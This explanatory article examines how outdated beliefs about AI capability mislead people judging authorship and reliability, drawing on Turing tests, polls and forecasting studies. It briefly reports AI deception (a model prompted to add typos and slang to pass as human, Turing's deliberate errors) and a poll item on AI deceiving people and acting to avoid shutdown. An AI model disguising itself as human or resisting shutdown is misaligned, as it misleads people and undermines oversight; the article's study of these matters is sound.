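# Outdated mental models of AI capability and misplaced trust

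## What is an outdated mental model of AI, and how can it misplace trust?

A mental model of AI is a person's picture of what an AI system can and cannot do, which they use to predict how it will behave and interpret what it produces. People build these pictures from the systems they have used or heard about. As the systems improve, a picture that fitted a chatbot of 2022 may badly misdescribe one of 2026. This matters whenever someone has to judge whether a text, photograph, voice or program came from a person, because the judgement rests partly on what they think a machine could not have made.

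In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a small experiment in Finland in which people reasoned this way. They ran a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026, in which a judge put written questions to two hidden respondents, a person and ChatGPT 5.2, and had to pick out the person. One judge asked what tips the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The first respondent answered, in loose spoken Finnish, that the child should not stress so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The advice played no part in the judge's decision. The judge chose the first respondent as the human because the answer was missing a comma and used a colloquial verb form that Segersven and Henttonen translate as "gonna".

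The researchers do not say which respondent was the model, but they present the exchange as their example of a misleading clue. Judges cited colloquial language in 23 of the experiment's 178 rounds, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, which is much worse than guessing. The model's prompt, which ChatGPT had drafted itself, told it to use incomplete sentences, minor hesitations and everyday expressions.

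Segersven and Henttonen partly attribute such failures to "outdated assumptions about what AI can and cannot do". That is plausible, but they did not ask the judges where the assumptions came from, and 83% of the people who registered for the study used language models at least monthly. A belief that AI does not write slang could come from using an old chatbot, or just as easily from using a new one that nobody has told to write casually.

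### From a belief about AI to misplaced trust

The general argument has four steps:

1. A person comes to believe, from experience of an earlier system, that AI cannot do X.
2. The person meets an output that shows X.
3. The person infers that a human made it.
4. The person gives the output, or its supposed maker, the trust that a human maker would deserve.

The reasoning is valid, since X would prove a human source if AI really could not do X. The weak point is the belief that AI cannot do X. That belief may well have been true when the person formed it, but they have little chance to notice when it stops being true, because nobody tells them that a message they took for human came from an AI.

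Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game, had already described how such beliefs form. Some people, he wrote, accept that machines may do many things but insist that no machine will ever have a sense of humour, fall in love or make mistakes. He thought they were generalising, mostly without knowing it, from the machines they had seen, which were all ugly and built for narrow purposes. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also explained how a machine could make mistakes. An interrogator might hope to identify it by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so a machine programmed for the game would put in errors on purpose. In a 1952 BBC interview, quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), he allowed it spelling mistakes as well, and the Finnish prompt later used the same trick.

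The imperfection heuristic is the belief that machines are flawless, so hesitations, errors and roughness show a human source. It has sometimes worked. *Normality and the Turing Test* cites Warwick and Shah's review of practical Turing tests, in which one judge correctly identified the human from the number of spelling mistakes.

A missing comma is an example of a cue: a feature of an output that people use to judge who or what made it. An outdated cue is one that separated human from AI output for earlier systems but no longer does. Many cues are unreliable for other reasons. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) had 4,600 people judge whether personal profiles, like those on dating, job and home-rental sites, were written by a human or AI. Readers took talk of family as a human sign, though it was equally common in both kinds of profile.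 They correctly treated nonsensical passages as a sign of AI. They were also slightly more likely to attribute profiles with grammatical errors to AI, although those profiles were more often human, which is the opposite of the Finnish judges' mistake. These readers apparently pictured AI as clumsy, while the Finns pictured it as too correct, so both groups underrated what it could write.

Capability lag is the gap that forms when people's beliefs about what AI can do fall behind what current systems can do. It is only one kind of mistake people make about AI. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites an older term, "user-synthesizer gap", for any mismatch between a user's picture of a code-writing tool and its real abilities, and warns about users who overestimate the tool and waste time on tasks it cannot do. Mistaken beliefs also don't have to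 be outdated. In a Turing test reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), some players thought ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was a person because they did not expect an AI to be rude.

Parts of a mental model can also become outdated separately. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), which reviews research on how these models shape trust and reliance, cites a study that found three components: beliefs about a system's overall behaviour, its knowledge of various topics, and its individual outputs. Someone may know that chatbots pass professional exams and still be sure that they never misspell a word.

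### How sure an outdated belief can make a reader

Suppose that half of all messages come from AI, and that 40% of human messages contain slang or typos. A reader thinks that only 2% of AI messages do. Out of 1,000 messages, this reader expects 200 with slang or typos from people and 10 from AI, and so gives such a message a 200 in 210 chance of being human, or about 95%. If 40% of AI messages in fact contain slang or typos, there are 200 from each source and the chance is only 50%.

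Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the two ingredients visible. In terms of odds it reads:

odds of human to AI, given a casual message = (odds of human to AI among all messages) × (share of human messages that are casual ÷ share of AI messages that are casual)

The odds on the right-hand side come from the base rate, which is the share of all outputs of a given kind that AI actually makes. The fraction reflects the belief about capability. For the reader above, the odds are 1 to 1 and the fraction is 40 ÷ 2, giving 20 to 1. If the reader also believes that only one message in twenty comes from AI, the starting odds become 19 to 1, the result is 380 to 1, and the reader is 99.7% sure.

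| Reader's belief about AI messages | Thinks half of all messages are AI-made | Thinks one in twenty is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 2% are casual | 95% sure of a human | 99.7% sure |
| 40% are casual (correct) | 50% (the right answer) | 95% sure |

A reader's beliefs about AI's capability and its prevalence can therefore both be out of date, and in this example either one alone causes about the same error. The reader in the bottom right-hand corner knows exactly how well AI imitates casual writing and is still 95% sure, so teaching them what AI can do would not help. The fraction can also drop below one. If someone has told the system to write casually and 80% of its messages come out that way, slang becomes evidence of AI, and the correct probability that a person wrote the message falls to one in three. The Finnish results look more like this than like a coin toss.

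The Finnish judges at least knew that exactly one of their two respondents was human, which Jones and Bergen count as an advantage of the three-party test. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people how much of what they read is AI-generated, and the share changes quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for web pages from a sample of 5.1 million, correcting for the detection software's errors. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varied by site, from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked, which are small-business and personal pages. A reader who still relies on a single figure learned two years ago would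 therefore be wrong about nearly all sites.

AI use is harder to count in personal messages, but Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, measured how much readers allow for it. In November 2024 they showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", such as a job application or a thank-you note. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Some readers were told that Alex had written the text unaided, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either; the rest were told nothing about AI. Readers in the "could be either" group rated Alex slightly lower than those told that Alex had written the text unaided, as if they put the chance of AI at 19.4%. It is hard to say whether that was too low. About 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks, but the share of messages involving AI may have been much smaller.

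Readers who were told nothing about whether Alex had used AI rated Alex as highly as readers who were told that Alex wrote every word, as if there were no chance that AI was involved. Yet when asked afterwards, participants guessed that 42% of Americans had used AI for messages at some point. This suggests that people can have a fairly current belief about how common AI use is without applying it when they judge a sender.

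### Separating two classes and leaning towards one answer

People judging whether something was made by AI can mistake AI output for human work, which is called misattribution, or mistake human work for AI output. Researchers track these mistakes with the true positive rate, which is the share of AI items that a judge correctly calls AI, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human items that the judge wrongly calls AI.

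The share of generated images a detector catches and the share of real ones it wrongly rejects mean little separately. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested how well people and AI models could tell real portraits from generated ones. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 96.2% of the generated faces, compared with 84.7% for the human observers. It did so by calling most of the images AI-generated, including 68.2% of the real photographs, whereas the people wrongly rejected 14.3% of the real ones.

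Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, therefore splits performance in two. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a judge separates the two classes, whichever answer the judge leans towards:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. When the two rates are equal, d′ is zero and the judge cannot tell the classes apart. On the portrait figures, d′ is roughly 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the model caught more fakes. Response bias is a tendency to answer "human" or "AI" regardless of the evidence. The usual measure is the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is zero for an even-handed judge, negative for one who leans towards "AI", and positive for one who leans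 towards "human".

People can be far worse at detecting AI in conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into small online groups to work on a task by text, without telling them that some teammates were AI. Afterwards, participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones. That gives a d′ of 0.117, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also tended to answer "human", which made up 65% of their answers excluding "not sure", although only 56% of the teammates they were judging were people. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), however, human interrogators distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones at above-chance levels, with a d′ of 0.77 in one task and 0.27 in another.

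The slang example shows how these measures change as a cue becomes outdated. A reader might call every casual message human and every tidy one AI. If the AI system writes casually 2% of the time, the reader catches 98% of its messages and wrongly flags the 60% of human messages that are tidy, for a d′ of about 1.8. If the system writes casually 40% of the time, the same rule gives 60% for both rates, and d′ is zero. Per 1,000 messages, half of them from AI, the number of AI messages taken for human rises from 10 to 200, while the number of human messages taken for AI stays at 300.

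### Trust in the maker and trust in the content

Misplaced trust is trust that an output's true source or reliability does not warrant. It can concern who made the output or whether the output is correct. These are separate questions, since both people and machines can write true or false reports.

For some messages, who wrote them matters more than what they say. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment thought far less of Alex, the sender, when they learned that a chatbot had written the email, although the words were the same, because a thank-you note is supposed to show something about the person who sends it. When people read a dosage instruction or a tax calculation, they mainly need it to be correct.

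In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 participants to rate the same news fragments on two scales, one from human to machine and the other from real to fake. Participants were right about AI origin 58.4% of the time and about fakes 68.1% of the time. When AI-written items were true, participants recognised the AI origin in only 44.6% of cases but judged the truth correctly in 65.8%. The AI-written fragments came from old models, GPT-4o at the newest, so these rates may have changed since. The more useful finding is that many readers judged a story's truth correctly even when they were wrong about who or what wrote it.

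An outdated mental model of AI can distort a reader's judgement of who wrote a text or how reliable it is. A reader who mistakes AI text for an expert's may assume it was written with an expert's care. A reader who knows that a text came from AI, but remembers the mistakes of an older system, may reject a correct answer, or may find none of those mistakes and conclude from their absence that the text is sound.

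Outdated beliefs could produce such errors, but they may not be the cause, and there are two rival explanations. The output may contain no signal that a person could use. A better-informed reader would then become less sure, like the one who moves from 95% to 50%, but no more accurate. Or people may assume a human source without considering the alternative, a habit that Yan and colleagues call a "tacit presumption of human identity". The communication researcher Jeff Hancock, in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), likens this habit to the way people take one another's honesty for granted. In that case, their beliefs about AI, old or new, would not affect their judgment.

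## How far do the public's beliefs about AI trail the systems?

Measuring capability lag directly means asking people what AI can do now and checking their answers against what it can actually do. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes close. Bryson Gillette conducted the survey, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it. In September and October 2025, the pollsters asked 2,000 American adults whether AI already had each ability on a list, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. Of these adults, 24% got at least 12 of the 16 answers right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

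Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Slightly under half knew it can deceive people, and fewer knew it can act to avoid being shut down. That looks like capability lag, since film recommendations are much older than any evidence of AI resisting shutdown. But the total score doesn't measure lag, because people could also lose marks by overrating AI. In their answer key, the pollsters counted feeling genuine emotions and running a successful company as beyond current systems, so someone who believed AI could do both would have scored lower.

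More recent polling has no correct answers to score responses against. In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* asked 1,110 American citizens whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person. A third said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. On questions that need complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better than people and 28% thought it was worse.

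Answers about whether AI "thinks better" can't be marked right or wrong, but some of them are hard to reconcile with test results. For *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. It got 82% right, while adults recruited online averaged 67%. School mathematics covers only a narrow part of reasoning, but that model was already almost three years old when more than a quarter of YouGov's respondents said that AI reasons worse than people.

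Neither survey can express the gap in months or years, or show whether it is growing.

### How often people see a current system

The remaining polling evidence is indirect. It covers how often people use AI and which versions they pay for. These habits limit what people could have seen AI do firsthand, but they don't show what people believe about it.

Half the American public has little first-hand experience of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *What do Americans think AI is?* and found that 87% had heard of AI chatbots but 51% did not use them. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults in March for the research group Epoch AI and found that 49% had used no AI service in the previous week. Among those who had, a third had used one on a single day, and 62% had done only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Other estimates of weekly use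 are higher, including 65% of adults in May in SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026).

The best figures on time since last use are in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June and July, 21% of adults said they had not used AI in the past month, and another 20% had used it once or twice. These surveys do not show how long ago the non-users last tried a chatbot, or which model they used.

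Few people pay for the strongest models. In the Ipsos survey, 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT and 1% paid for Claude, while employers or schools paid for another 3% and 1%. CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI* reports that only 3% of households pay for any AI for personal use. Only 9% of people who had used AI in the past week had ever tried an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. That is about one in twenty of all adults. Many people also don't know which model they are using. When Ipsos asked how often a service had switched them to a slower or less capable version, a quarter of users were not sure.

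A free user may well be talking to a recent model, and someone who never uses a chatbot can still read about them, so these figures don't measure outdated belief. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the best scorers used AI about as often as adults overall, although the worst scorers were more likely than others never to have used it.

### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, offered an explanation for the gap in a reply on the social network X. The original post claimed that people are awed by AI exactly to the extent that they use it to code. Karpathy based his explanation on reactions he saw in his own feed, so it is an informed observation, not a measurement.

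Karpathy thought the gap came partly from when people had tried AI and how much they had paid for it. He suspected that many had used the free tier of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laughed at the models' quirks and invented facts, and at viral videos of OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash. But free and older models did not show what the best systems of 2026 could do.

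The voice mode was especially misleading. As the programmer Willison (2026) remarked, people naturally assume that an AI they can talk to must be the smartest one, but the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. A model's answers about itself are not always reliable, but that date fits the period of GPT-4o, which was then about two years old.

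Karpathy thought paying more would not have closed the gap, because the biggest improvements were in technical fields. Someone who spent $200 a month but used AI for search, writing and advice would still see much less progress. One reason he gave is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the result. Tests can show whether a program works, but there is no comparable test for a good letter. The other reason is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so the companies concentrate on it.

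The people most impressed by AI both paid for the best agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples of the models they used, inside the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. These users could give a model access to a computer terminal and watch it solve problems that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy argued that both groups were describing something real. The voice mode failed trivial questions, and the top Codex model spent an hour restructuring an entire code base or finding security holes. He also passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, attracted so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agentic models.

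The polls fit this account fairly well. Among weekly users in Ipsos's poll, 80% had used AI to look things up, but only 37% had ever used it for technical work. In YouGov's poll, heavy users rated AI higher than light users did on factual knowledge, complex reasoning and creativity, possibly because they had seen more of what it can do, or because people who already think well of AI use it more.

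If Karpathy is right, the public's beliefs about AI should be most out of date for programming and much less so for everyday prose. Someone with a year-old idea of AI writing could still misjudge whether a person or a model wrote a message, because a model can write slang when asked.

### Why a belief survives the system it came from

Suppose someone asked a free chatbot an easy question early in 2025 and got a silly answer. They are unlikely to revise their opinion, for several reasons.

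People who have seen a chatbot fail may not try again, or not often enough to notice a change, and they may not expect one. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a London university use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's web browser, and interviewed them about how they thought it worked. Most thought of it as a kind of search engine. Participants commonly believed that the same question would get the same answer in future, as long as the web sources had not changed. Anyone who believes this has little reason to repeat a test that the chatbot failed. Users also can't tell from a product's name that it has changed, because companies replace the model behind it and keep the name.

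If people do go back to a system, their first attempt affects how they judge it. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's initial expectations anchored their later experience, and those who saw a system's weaknesses early on then underestimated it.

Meanwhile, they hear about AI from other people, who share clips like the car wash video. It is funny because any adult would get the answer right. A video of a chatbot answering correctly would hardly spread, so a person who relies on shared clips keeps seeing failures however good the systems become. Karpathy had no figures for how much these clips change people's minds.

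AI's abilities are also very uneven. Dreyfuss and Raux note that ChatGPT passed an exam from a Wharton MBA course but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Researchers call this a "jagged technological frontier". Somebody who retests a chatbot with their old question may therefore see the same mistake even if the system has improved enormously at other things, and they will be misled if they infer too much from it.

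### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers looked for pairs where they would.

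The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It estimated a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A single silly answer can therefore lower someone's opinion of a system in general. In one of the researchers' examples, seeing a model answer a basic question about colours correctly would probably not change anyone's opinion of its ability in chemistry, but seeing it answer incorrectly might well.

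The study's main result, however, concerned too much confidence. Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models, using this score:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α sets how much wrong answers count. An α of 1 suits a person who would use the model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who would use it only above 99%. On a scale rescaled to run from zero to one, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). People saw it answer well and trusted it on questions it then got wrong.

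That reversal is small, because at 99% all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. The beliefs were also the small model's predictions of what people would think about systems that have long been superseded.

Dreyfuss and Raux's later experiments help to explain the pattern. They propose that people judge AI as they would judge a person, by assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI:

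perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1. When λ is high, people take failure on an easy problem as proof of low ability and success on a hard one as proof of high ability. Both inferences are sensible about humans, but they were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5, which failed about a fifth of the mathematics problems whether people found them easy or hard.

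In one study, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 predicted another person's. For each additional percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, the forecasts fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's actual results barely varied with how hard people found the problem. Participants also lowered their forecasts more after a failure on an easy problem and raised them more after a success on a hard one. As Raux put it in Colloquy's *Pitfalls of anthropomorphism*, people overestimate AI on easier problems and underestimate it on harder ones.

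Practice only partly corrected this. Participants in another experiment chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People were better at the easy problems (78% to 66%) and the AI was far better at the hard ones (66% to 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, only 55% of participants ended up splitting it this way, and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73% split the work correctly and 15% gave it everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the percentages are rough.

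In a field experiment, about 900 current or expecting parents saw real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Most of Dewey's answers were very helpful, but these errors were all equally useless. Some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than a discussion of baby food. Of the parents who saw understandable errors, 49% later asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones.

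The same thing happens with machines that don't talk. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system that detects people. They lowered their ratings by about 30 points if it missed someone, and by about 12 more if a human would easily have spotted the person.

Projection can lead people to underestimate AI at first and overestimate it later. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory implies that people adopt a technology that keeps improving later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that humans still do better. They derived this mathematically and have not tested it on real users over time, but it would explain how the same person could dismiss AI one year and trust it too much the next.

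### Where people expect too much

Some studies find that people overestimate AI from the start. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants overrated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

People who understand what AI can do can still be wrong about whether it helps. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reported three experiments with 2,691 participants and 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The first group expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier versions,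 it made people about 10 seconds slower.

The participants accurately forecast their unaided times but underestimated how long using a chatbot would take. Writing the prompt and getting it to the model took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 43.3 seconds they had predicted for the whole task. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an old model by then, but a more capable model would not have sped up the typing. Because the delay came from typing, the finding is weak evidence about longer jobs, where typing a request is a small part of the work.

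Experience with the chatbot made the problem worse. Participants who had to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% of those who had done the first two alone, and they were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The researchers measured this effect within one session, so it may not last, but it counts against the idea that people would form accurate beliefs if they used AI more.

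Overestimating AI's accuracy can do more harm than losing a few seconds. In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 American adults, more than a quarter said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Some of those answers were surely trivial or correct, so the figure shows how much people rely on AI, not how often that reliance is mistaken.

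Seymour and colleagues observed how such reliance develops. Their participants knew that chatbots make things up and said that important answers needed checking. Yet when Copilot listed its sources, most took the links as sufficient proof and did not open them. When an answer was poor, they often blamed their own wording rather than the system. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged the answer reliable because it cited a health service website. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to advertise Sage and Thyme, a training course in how to talk to people in distress.

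## Do experts' beliefs trail the systems too?

If people fall behind because they rarely see a current system, experts should do better than the public, since many use the newest models at work and hear about results early. Three groups of experts have recorded predictions with dates attached: AI researchers, professional forecasters, and specialists in fields where AI is now used, such as mathematics.

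A prediction is only indirect evidence of capability lag, because someone may know exactly what today's systems can do and still misjudge how fast they will improve. But underestimating the pace makes people more likely to hold outdated beliefs about current systems.

### Predictions from just before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It ended a month before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people whose predictions had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about world politics. They gave probabilities, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

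The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. On four measures of AI progress, participants had thought the actual result unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
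| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four, although the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole set of questions. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but it may have made the superforecasters less accurate on AI.

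Participants were too optimistic about two technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the underestimate was particular to AI. However, the four AI results are not independent tests, because the same advances in language models lie behind them.

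### How far AI researchers moved their dates

AI researchers know the technology better than most superforecasters do, but their forecasts have been unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares a 2016 survey with similar ones from 2022 and 2023, which received 738 and 2,778 responses from people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

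Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved one year earlier in the six years between the first two surveys, then 13 years earlier in the roughly 15 months between the last two, during which ChatGPT came out.

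The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year of the survey did. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of automating every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, which is nearly the same thing, the answer was 2116. The jump between 2022 and 2023 also appears among people who answered the same version of the question, so the change was real and looks like experts catching up. But the dates depend too much on wording to show how far behind anyone was.

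The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both later surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had considered in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. If researchers had been steadily underestimating AI, those dates would have moved earlier.

The survey might have detected capability lag in the strict sense, because Grace and colleagues kept old tasks on the list even if AI could already do them. A researcher who in October 2023 thought AI was still years away from writing a good high-school history essay would have been behind. But the curves they fitted cover only future dates, so the average forecast for every task falls in the future, no matter how many respondents thought AI could already do it.

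### Forecasts made since 2025

People who follow AI closely have recently done much better, at least on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts that 421 people had made about a year ahead. Most of them had come to the survey through an AI newsletter or its X account, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of experts.

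| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

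The survey's respondents were almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low three times. Their largest error, on revenue, was partly due to outdated information. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total by the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from expecting too little growth.

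Others expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described AI systems automating AI research within a few years. A follow-up by the same team, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as predicted. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters associated with the scenario, moved their dates for human-level AI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* recounts. If their beliefs had only trailed the systems, every correction would have been toward earlier dates.

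FRI now questions a standing panel of more than 330 AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. We don't yet know which group is closer on that, but one of the panel's short-term forecasts began to look wrong before the survey had closed.

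The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that included forecasts of a measure by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, expressed as the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened with over seven months of the year left.

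The panel had started from the best published measurement, which by then no longer described the best system. Members of the public who took the same survey were further behind, expecting AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics is a harder test because some of its problems have gone unsolved for decades. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven and offered a prize for each. In August and September 2025, FRI asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on the survey. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

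The 10% does not show that the experts were wrong about AI, because a low forecast could reflect either doubt about AI or the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster on the panel, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median.

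In their written reasons, several panellists with low forecasts argued that language models were the wrong kind of system and that the problems would need new architectures. One specialist wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but did not seem capable of such creative work "at all". That may have been a fair description of the models of mid-2025, but anyone who still believed it at the end of 2026 would have been badly out of date.

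Older forecasts gave even later dates. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a median of December 2035 for AI to solve one independently and have the proof published in a journal, though only 17 people made forecasts. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem from a list without further human input. On the chart of expected dates, this comes after 2047, the date for machines that can do every task. That order makes no sense, since "every task" includes mathematics.

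Even so, the date was probably more than 20 years too late. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model had found the argument, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

### What specialists said about their own fields

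The two cases here come from FRI publications of late 2025 that compared a sceptic's view with an optimist's on the same question, before anyone knew who was right. This choice is meant to avoid picking out specialists' worst predictions about AI and ignoring the ones that held up.

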